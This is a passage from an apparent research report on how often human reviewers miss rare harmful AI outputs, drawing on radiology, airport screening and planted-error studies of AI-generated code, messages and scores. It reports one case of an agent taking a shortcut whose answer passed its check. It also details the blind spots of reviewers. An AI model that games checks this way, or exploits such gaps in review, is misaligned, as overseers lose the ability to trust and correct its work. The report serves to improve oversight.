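| "Take as many as you need", and nothing else | Exposed by its length | Exposed as a sentence that matches no other | Exposed near the top |
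| Leaves out the usual warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol | Hidden unless the reviewer checks for the warning | One line missing from a group of 40, which is easy to overlook | Mostly hidden if the rest is typical |
| Correct advice written as a poem | Stands out, but harmless | Stands out, but harmless | Near the top, but harmless |

Sorting by distance helps a reviewer find harmful replies that also have unusual wording. It is a poor safeguard against a model that gives dangerous advice in its normal style, and the reviewer will spend some of the time it saves on poems and other harmless oddities. A reviewer could read the top of the sorted list and then scan the aligned sentences. Doing both would expose the careless one-line reply and might also expose the wrong number.

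The missing warning could still escape notice, since an omission leaves nothing on the screen to look at. The simplest remedy is to display a count beside each group of similar sentences, such as "39 of 40 replies". Gero and colleagues list a per-group sentence count as a possible addition to their tool. A count would also help with a batch of 4,000 replies, where nobody could see that a column was one line short.

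## Studies of radiologists and airport screeners

Radiologists and airport screeners have spent decades looking for rare, serious items in long runs of harmless ones, and researchers have counted how many they miss. Breast cancer screening is the best-studied case. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have cancer, and a radiologist may read thousands of cases a year. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, radiologists are experts and know that a miss can be fatal.

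### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into a hospital's ordinary screening work. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added case went to one of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part, and none reported recognizing a case as an addition. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours.

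| | Clinic (about 1% prevalence) | Laboratory (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically reliable, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

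The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues could not avoid this, because radiologists would have noticed if half of their patients suddenly had cancer, and nobody could read thousands of normal cases in a laboratory. They argue that motivation doesn't explain the result, since people should try harder for patients they believe are real. Other differences still could, such as interruptions in the clinic or extra care from people who know they are taking a test.

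The formulas for sensitivity and criterion also suggest that a stricter criterion was not the only difference between the clinic and the laboratory. Based on the averages, c was 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists did want more evidence in the clinic. But d′ was also lower there, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. If only the criterion had changed, missing 30% of the cancers should have come with false alarms for about 5 of the 50 women without cancer, and there were 10. Numbers this small could mislead, but rarity may account for only part of the gap in misses. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, however, estimates that rarity might cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening, which would be nearly all of the gap.

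### Airport screeners

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) ran a similar test with newly trained airport screeners. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners spotted threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could explain some of this, because the set with many threats came late.

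Practice is a less likely explanation for the results in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), because the order of the two tests varied between screeners. Buser and colleagues had 71 professional screeners take an hour-long test twice, three to five weeks apart. Half of the bags contained a threat in one test, and one in eight did in the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

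The screeners knew in advance how common threats would be, but the effect on their decisions took time to develop. False alarms rose from the first 20 minutes to the next 20 when threats were common, and fell when they were rare. Half an hour of harmless outputs may therefore affect a reviewer of AI behavior more than a warning that harm is rare. This inference is moderately strong because it concerns willingness to flag, which is not specific to X-rays.

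Buser also found that d′ appeared to rise when threats were rare, which would mean that screeners became better at detection with fewer threats to find. She considers this implausible and blames the assumption that the two bell curves of evidence are equally wide. A measure called dₐ drops that assumption:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the harmless items' curve divided by the width of the targets' curve. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. Buser estimated s at 0.65, so the evidence varied more for bags with threats than for harmless bags. Evidence from harmful AI outputs may well vary more too, since harm ranges from blatant to barely visible. If the same value applied to mammograms, the averages from Evans and colleagues would give a dₐ of 1.3 in the clinic and 1.9 in the laboratory, so the equal-width assumption doesn't explain the lower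 sensitivity in the clinic.

Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, report that security professionals failed to detect rare fake IDs, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes similar effects of rarity on experts who check cervical cancer tests. Trained reviewers of AI behavior will probably also miss a larger share of harmful outputs when harm is rare, though how much larger is unknown.

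### Uninterrupted batches

In breast screening, reading many mammograms in one batch has mostly reduced false alarms without a measurable drop in the number of cancers detected. *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compares about 91,000 examinations that radiologists read either in batches or with interruptions. Some included tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices.

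| Examination | How radiologists read it | Number | Women recalled for more tests | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tomosynthesis | In a batch | 9,832 | 9.98% | 4.27 |
| Without tomosynthesis | With interruptions | 49,496 | 11.3% | 4.44 |
| With tomosynthesis | In a batch | 7,075 | 6.98% | 5.37 |
| With tomosynthesis | With interruptions | 24,380 | 8.30% | 5.41 |

The comparison showed reliable differences in recall but not in cancers found. But radiologists found only about 80 cancers in the batches, too few to rule out a modest loss in detection. The comparison was also a retrospective one of ordinary work, so the two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty.

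In *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care*, Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024) tested the same nine radiologists with and without interruptions, using a fixed set of 150 mammograms, 25 of which showed subtle cancers. The recall rate rose from 31.4% without interruptions to 35.4% with them, and accuracy fell from 73.6% to 69.5%. Each difference is about six cases in 150, as would be expected if interruptions added six false alarms and did not change the number of cancers found.

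False alarms can fall within the first three cases of a batch. EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis* summarizes a study by Abbey and colleagues of more than 120,000 tomosynthesis examinations. The false-alarm rate averaged 15.5% for the first case in a batch and 10.5% for the third, while the share of cancers found stayed stable. Radiologists also spent half a minute less on each case without cancer.

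These results give moderately strong support for protecting AI reviewers from interruptions, but not for showing many outputs on screen at once. A radiologist reading a batch still judges one woman's images at a time, which corresponds to showing outputs one after another rather than in a grid.

### Case order and long sessions

The largest experiment on batches took place in England, where two people read every screening mammogram. If readers' attention faded during a batch and both used the same order, they would both read the same women's mammograms least well. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues therefore had the two readers go through a random half of the batches in opposite orders. The trial included 360 readers at 46 centers and about 1.19 million women, with a median batch size of 35.

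Changing the order made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite directions and in 0.87% when they worked in the same direction. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.02 points to a gain of 0.04, so a gain of that size is unlikely.

Individual readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, so there was no decline in detection for the new order to correct. The share of women they wanted to recall did fall, from 6.4% to 4.6%. However, a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and attention might fade later.

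Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to study longer sessions. They joined successive batches into one session unless the reader had gone at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. They also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed from symptoms within three years of screening, to estimate how many the readers had missed.

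The share of cancers found did not measurably change over as many as 200 cases. Recalls fell from 4.66% of women to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. After a break, the recall rate rose partway back to its earlier level. Easier cases at the end of a batch could not explain the trend, because recalls fell whichever end the reader started from.

Most of these readers were therefore becoming faster and more reluctant to recall women, much as people do when targets are rare, but with no obvious increase in missed cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers started with such a low threshold that raising it mainly spared women with minimal signs of cancer from recall. In the earlier example of a reviewer with 1,000 outputs, moving the criterion from 0 to 0.76 avoided 39 false alarms for each additional harmful output missed, while moving it from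 0.76 to 1.29 avoided only 7 or 8.

A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and about 610,000 women, described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, found a small drop in cancer detection as sessions went on. Over the first 100 cases of a session, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women and detected cancers by 0.2 per 1,000, or one fewer cancer detected for every 50 fewer false alarms. The researchers could not exclude other causes, such as radiologists setting difficult cases aside for later.

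Evidence from airports also gives little support for very short sessions. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, but Buser's screeners maintained their performance for an hour. Breaks did not affect performance, although screeners who had none reported more distress. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners' hit rate fell with time only when they inspected many images per minute. Buser reviews a study by Meuter and Lacherez that found a drop of two percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, and only at more than 5.4 images per minute.

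Pace may therefore matter more than session length, at least up to an hour or two. Radiologists can look at a difficult mammogram for as long as they need, but someone reviewing AI outputs under an hourly quota may not be able to. Reviewers of short replies can probably work for an hour without a large loss of accuracy if they set their own pace. Laboratory studies of mind wandering are more concerning, but their participants had much less at stake. Neither kind of evidence is much help for transcripts that each take an hour to read.

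### Harms that nobody asked about

All of these people knew what they were looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists would notice something unexpected. The 24 radiologists searched for lung nodules in five CT scans, each a stack of at least 100 images that the radiologist scrolls through. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

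*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. The radiologists were looking for small white spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. A reviewer checking an agent's work for coding errors might similarly miss a step where the agent copied a password.

A gorilla has no medical significance, though, and ignoring it may be part of doing the job well. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid one in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. They interpret this as a sign of expertise, because experts filter out what doesn't help them match prints.

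Radiologists also overlook things that matter. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* examines 84 breast cancers that were visible on chest scans taken before the patients were diagnosed. The radiologists who first read the scans missed 64.3% of the cancers. Three radiologists who later reviewed the scans, knowing that the patients had been diagnosed with breast cancer, were 81–90% accurate. The comparison is unfair to the original radiologists, who didn't have that knowledge, and they were most likely to miss small or faint cancers. Still, the result suggests that many of the missed cancers were visible to someone with a reason to look.

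The experiment closest to AI review used text. In *Don't blink* (2021), Kates, Perche and colleagues gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one and describe any abnormalities. The researchers had inserted an irrelevant sentence into one report, in the middle of a passage about bones and the spine. Of the 44 doctors who were given a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75% noted it, compared with 22% of the 46 who were given a normal result from an eye examination.

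The difference may exaggerate how many doctors failed to notice the eye examination. They used the form to report abnormalities, so a doctor who noticed a normal result in the wrong place may have seen no reason to mention it. But colleagues who knew about the inserted text found it easily when they looked. This is moderately strong evidence that reviewers will miss a harmful sentence more often when it matches the style of the surrounding text than when it is outlandish, unless they are looking for that kind of sentence.

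Drew and colleagues' scans also resemble long transcripts in that a radiologist sees only one slice at a time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes two ways of searching them. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one area while scrolling through the whole stack, then did the same for another area. "Scanners" looked all over each slice and went through the stack more slowly, perhaps only once. The data could not show which method was better, but there were hints that a larger share of misses in stacks than in single images happen because the radiologist never looks at the target. One possible reason is that people overestimate how much of a stack they have covered. Reviewers may do the same with transcripts, though the evidence for this is weak.

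### A second finding after a first

Finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to report another in the same image. Researchers first called this *satisfaction of search*, because they thought people stopped looking once they found something. Berbaum and colleagues showed that stopping early was not the main reason, and many researchers now use the more neutral term *subsequent search misses*. *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives the example of a reader who finds a cancer in one breast and overlooks another in the opposite breast.

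Several causes seem to make people miss a second target after finding the first. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* explains that people often keep searching after a first find, but remembering what they found and where distracts them. The first find can also steer the search toward similar items. In one experiment, people who had found a light-colored T were less likely to find a dark one.

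Some people do stop searching too soon, and the *marginal value theorem*, from the study of animal foraging, describes when. Under this rule, a forager should leave a bush once it yields berries more slowly than the field does on average. Suppose a reviewer finds one problem every 20 minutes on average and has just found the obvious problem in a transcript. If finding another would probably take 40 minutes, the reviewer will find more problems per hour by moving to the next transcript. The rule works for berries because they are all worth about the same, but a reviewer who follows it could miss the most serious problem in the batch.

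How much this matters depends on the reviewer's task. If they only have to mark each transcript as harmful or harmless, finding one harmful act is enough. If they also have to judge how serious the harm was, or list every kind of misbehavior, they could record a rude message and miss the deleted backup. The inference is moderately strong for several problems in one transcript, because the effect occurs with both medical images and simple letters. It is weak for problems in different outputs, because the experiments tested several targets in a single display.

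### Checking for misses afterwards

Doctors have a way to discover misses that reviewers of AI behavior mostly lack. A cancer that a radiologist overlooks will often grow until another test or the patient's symptoms reveal it, and doctors can then re-examine the old images. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, radiologists did this for 1,225 women and judged that earlier readers had missed 22% of the cancers. Another 32% had shown only minimal signs. In the English data, readers found 8,761 cancers at screening and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years, so screening caught about 81% of the known total.

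Users also discover some harmful AI outputs later, such as when they find that an agent has deleted their files. But a user who follows slightly wrong medical advice may never connect it with what happened next. A developer who counted only complaints would therefore underestimate how many harmful outputs reviewers missed, especially those that cause less obvious harm.

The targets in AI review are also less well defined. A biopsy can usually establish whether a woman has cancer, but two careful people can disagree about whether a reply is manipulative, and therefore about whether a reviewer who passed it made a mistake. Airport screening is closer to AI review in this respect, although whether a bag contains a bomb still has a definite answer. Buser notes that the list of prohibited items is long and changes as new threats emerge, and that a bomb can have almost any shape.

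Images also give experts a fast first impression that text does not. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experts can sometimes sense an abnormality within 250 milliseconds of seeing a medical image, which can guide the rest of their search. The findings about willingness to flag therefore carry over to text better than those about how quickly or thoroughly experts search.

The absence of later diagnoses also gives less reason to expect AI reviewers to maintain their performance as well as the English readers did over 200 cases. Each of those readers had to read at least 5,000 cases a year, and each center reviewed its missed cancers every month. That feedback may have helped keep their thresholds low enough that a drift toward fewer recalls did little damage. An AI reviewer who starts with a stricter threshold and never hears about misses could overlook more harmful outputs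 with the same drift.

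## Studies of people checking the work of AI systems

Several research groups have planted errors in the work of AI systems and counted how many of the errors people caught. These studies are closer to AI review than X-ray studies are, because most of the material is text or code. In three of them, people missed more than half of the errors.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and people could read, edit or run it, or question the agent, before handing it in. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two more it failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The instructions included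 a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their code met every requirement. On the 43 tasks where they had left the defect in place, they gave a 4 or 5 on 34 (79%). If an organization had given a second look only to outputs that reviewers marked as unsure, and a rating of 3 or lower counted as unsure, the second look would have covered nine of the 43 missed defects.

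Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones.

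One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither would testing a canceled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how close people came to a revealing test of this kind:

| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
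| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested anything specific to the task. But people did some extra checking on 65 of the 71 tasks, so a log of their activity would have looked reassuring. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, but people who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

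A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task the agent completed correctly came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore people's trust in the agent.

The evidence for this is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and difficulty varied widely, with people fixing 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Adjusting for each task's difficulty did not remove the difference. But people also fixed about 40% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round of three tasks. If extra care had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 40%, not fallen to 9%. Either the correct task made people less careful than they had been at the start, or the drop was largely due to chance. These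 results are therefore only weak evidence that a run of harmless outputs would make an AI reviewer less careful in the same way.

Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first set and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks the second time, but they recognized more defects. Seeing what they had missed may have helped, and so may practice. Their average confidence hardly changed.

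### Planted errors in messages and ratings

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

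In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Even so, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer read an output carefully. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show whether they would have recognized the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

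In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people who were checking an AI judge. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

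Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement as 1 or 2. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. The experts were somewhat worse at telling errors from correct scores than the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' clinic (d′ = 1.4), and much more reluctant to object.

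Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which swap the best possible score for the worst or the reverse. Some of the misses may have been reasonable, because teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion and the experts' own scores often differed. A neutral 3 also counted as a miss, even if the expert had doubts.

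When the AI's score was a planted error, the experts revised their own score in 21% of cases. Only 17% of those revisions moved toward the AI's score, which is about 4% of all cases with a planted error. The experts had already committed to a score before they saw the AI's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. By contrast, the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study received the draft along with the patient's message.

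Errors were common in all three studies:

| Study | Share of items with a planted error | Planted errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 33% silent, another 33% visible | 61% of silent defects |
| Biro and colleagues | 22% | 67% |
| Dong and colleagues | 25% of the scores analyzed | 56% |

People in these studies also checked only a few items, one at a time. The studies therefore don't test what happens when one output in a thousand is harmful, or when a reviewer has hundreds to check. People usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so they could miss even more of them in batch review. This inference is moderately strong, but higher stakes might reduce misses. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks had felt unimportant, so there seemed little need to check hard.

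Even if the rarity of harmful outputs did not affect the reviewer, the rates Dong and colleagues reported would be a problem in a large batch. At those rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful, would catch about four of the harmful ones and flag 99 harmless ones.

People have done much better with some other kinds of AI output. *For the record*, a review of speech tools for medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in those notes were very common before review. A clinician who has just seen the patient can also check the note against memory, whereas someone reviewing an agent's transcript usually has no memory of the events.

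The evidence on omissions is mixed. *For the record* suggests that they may be especially hard to spot. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The language models that Fox and colleagues tested as judges did much worse on omissions, so we can't assume that people and automated screeners will overlook the same things.

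### How people check agents at work

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described several shortcuts for reviewing an agent's code. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, although a silent defect by definition passes them. Others skimmed summaries and file names for anything odd. One gave two agents the same task and trusted the results more when they agreed.

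Developers also trusted agents more in areas they didn't know well. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to check. Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks.

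A reviewer who checks only the result can miss a faulty method, even if they check the result perfectly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

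A reviewer scanning a hundred such answers would have seen nothing unusual, because the fault was not in the answer. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that reviewers can't find some faults by looking at final outputs, however they are displayed.

Passi and Singh describe a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A person reading at 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read them all.

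Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make such records easier to check. They first watched 12 people work with an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in an online shopping cart when the cart held only two.

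The researchers then built an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it than with the old display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the result is a reason to measure how many errors people catch with a new display, not just whether they like it or finish sooner.

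### More code and thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records to study code review among 802 developers at a software company as AI greatly increased the amount of code to check. Developers usually propose a change to shared code by opening a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as created by AI.

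| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, and most of the additional work went into approvals without comment. If the earlier figures all describe the same period, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

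A reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't show how closely people looked. Developers also did not review AI-written code less thoroughly than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

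*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People there typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, AI-assisted pull requests were getting 36% as many review comments per thousand lines as pull requests had in early 2024, and those made without AI were getting 46% as many.

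Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a set from the code-sharing site GitHub had no review. AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. People who got involved often told an agent what to change instead of writing a review, so counts of human reviews can leave out some human checking.

### What a steady revert rate can hide

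At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo merged changes, fell slightly. We might expect that share to rise if reviewers were letting more faults through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

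A revert happens only if a fault gets past review, someone later notices it, and the developers undo the change instead of patching it:

reverts = merged faults × share that someone notices × share of those that developers undo

The company records the number of reverts but none of the three quantities on the right. The invented figures below show how review could become much worse while the revert rate stayed the same. For simplicity, developers in this example revert every fault they notice.

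| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty pull requests | 50 | 100 |
| Faults caught in review | 30 | 20 |
| Faults merged | 20 | 80 |
| Merged faults noticed and reverted | 10 | 20 |
| Reverts as a share of pull requests | 1% | 1% |
| Faults still in the code | 10 | 60 |

Here reviewers catch 60% of faults at first and only 20% later, yet the revert rate stays at 1% because developers notice half of the merged faults at first and only a quarter later. Developers could plausibly notice a smaller share if fewer people read the code, since reading it is one way to find faults. Recent changes have also had less time to cause noticeable problems.

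The revert rate also gives every fault the same weight, whether a change leaked customers' data or broke a button. A steady rate could equally be good news, because the AI's code might contain fewer faults than the code people used to write, or the automated reviewers might catch faults that people no longer catch. To tell these possibilities apart, the company would need an independent estimate of the faults in its merged code, for example from experts who re-examined a random sample of changes.

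### Why people miss errors in AI work

A reviewer can miss an error because of a failure of perception, misplaced trust, lack of skill or lack of time. A follow-up test could help to separate these causes:

| Cause | What the reviewer would do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Failure of perception | Recognize the error at once when someone points to a passage they had looked at |
| Misplaced trust | Find the error when told that the output contains one |
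| Lack of skill | Fail to recognize the error even when someone points to it |
| Lack of time | Find the error when given longer, without any other hint |

The misspelled drug name is probably the best example of a perceptual failure, since the physicians presumably knew the correct name. Perceptual failure is harder to identify in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. In five of the 43 failures, people had evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it, and some may not have understood what the evidence meant. Others may have overlooked a faulty line while making general checks. The eye-movement measures were how often and how far people's eyes moved, which doesn't show whether they read a particular line.

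Misplaced trust fits more of those failures. One participant said they had assumed the code was correct because it passed the test cases and the required checks. Such trust is often sensible, since 14 of the 18 drafts that Biro and colleagues showed physicians had no planted error. It becomes a problem when people stop checking the cases that matter. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after an agent repeatedly asks for permission. Their position paper draws on other research and includes no new measurement of how common this is.

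Skill matters too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of using AI agents did no better than those with less. Knowledge of the subject can be just as important. In one of Dong and colleagues' videos, the narrator put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it, a problem that a clearer layout would not have solved.

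Lack of time is the hardest cause to judge from these studies. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But fixing a defect takes time, and people moved on when they were satisfied with their code, so many of the short checks probably reflect trust more than lack of time. Time pressure is a more likely explanation at the company He and colleagues studied, where the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the company's records don't include which faults the reviewers missed.

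The causes can also reinforce one another. A developer with too many pull requests to read has a reason to rely on passing tests, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on AI for long enough lose some of the skill they need to check its work. We can learn little from the experiments on averages, changes and rare targets about a reviewer who reads a harmful passage carefully but doesn't know that it is wrong.

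## Trials of ways to make reviewers catch more rare items

For about two decades, researchers have looked for ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Most of the obvious methods have failed, and several that reduce misses also make people flag more harmless items.

### Longer and more thorough searching

Making people take longer may not help them find rare targets, even if they miss those targets because they stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues issued "speeding tickets" to people who answered too fast. People then took longer to answer "absent" but were no more accurate, perhaps because they had already decided and were only waiting. A minimum reading time for each AI output could fail in the same way. This inference is moderately strong, because people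 can wait out a timer whatever is on the screen.

Warning people about the low-prevalence effect didn't remove it, according to Celani and Guevara Pinto (2024) in *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect*. They tried a less direct method, mixing the searches with a task that made people attend either to small details or to the whole. The detail task made people look at more items in the searches than the other task did, but it didn't reduce the effect.

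Peltier and Becker showed people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Targets appeared in 10% of the pictures, and gray shading separated the areas people had viewed from the rest:

| Pictures | How the shading worked | Targets found without shading | Targets found with shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where's Waldo?" scenes | Lifted from an area when the person looked at it | 65% | 76% |
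| "Where's Waldo?" scenes | Covered an area after the person looked at it | 66% | 53% |
| "Where's Waldo?" scenes | Lifted from one area after another automatically | 71% | 59% |
| Letters | Lifted from an area when the person looked at it | 35% | 37% |
| Letters | Covered an area after the person looked at it | 35% | 32% |

Peltier and Becker conclude that the one improvement was probably due to chance. They suspect that the shading in the crowded scenes discouraged people from returning to areas they had only partly inspected. A transcript viewer that grays out messages once they have been on the screen could likewise discourage reviewers from returning to messages they had only partly read. This inference is moderately strong, since when people turned virtual cubes to look for a T, most of their misses also occurred when the T had been in view.

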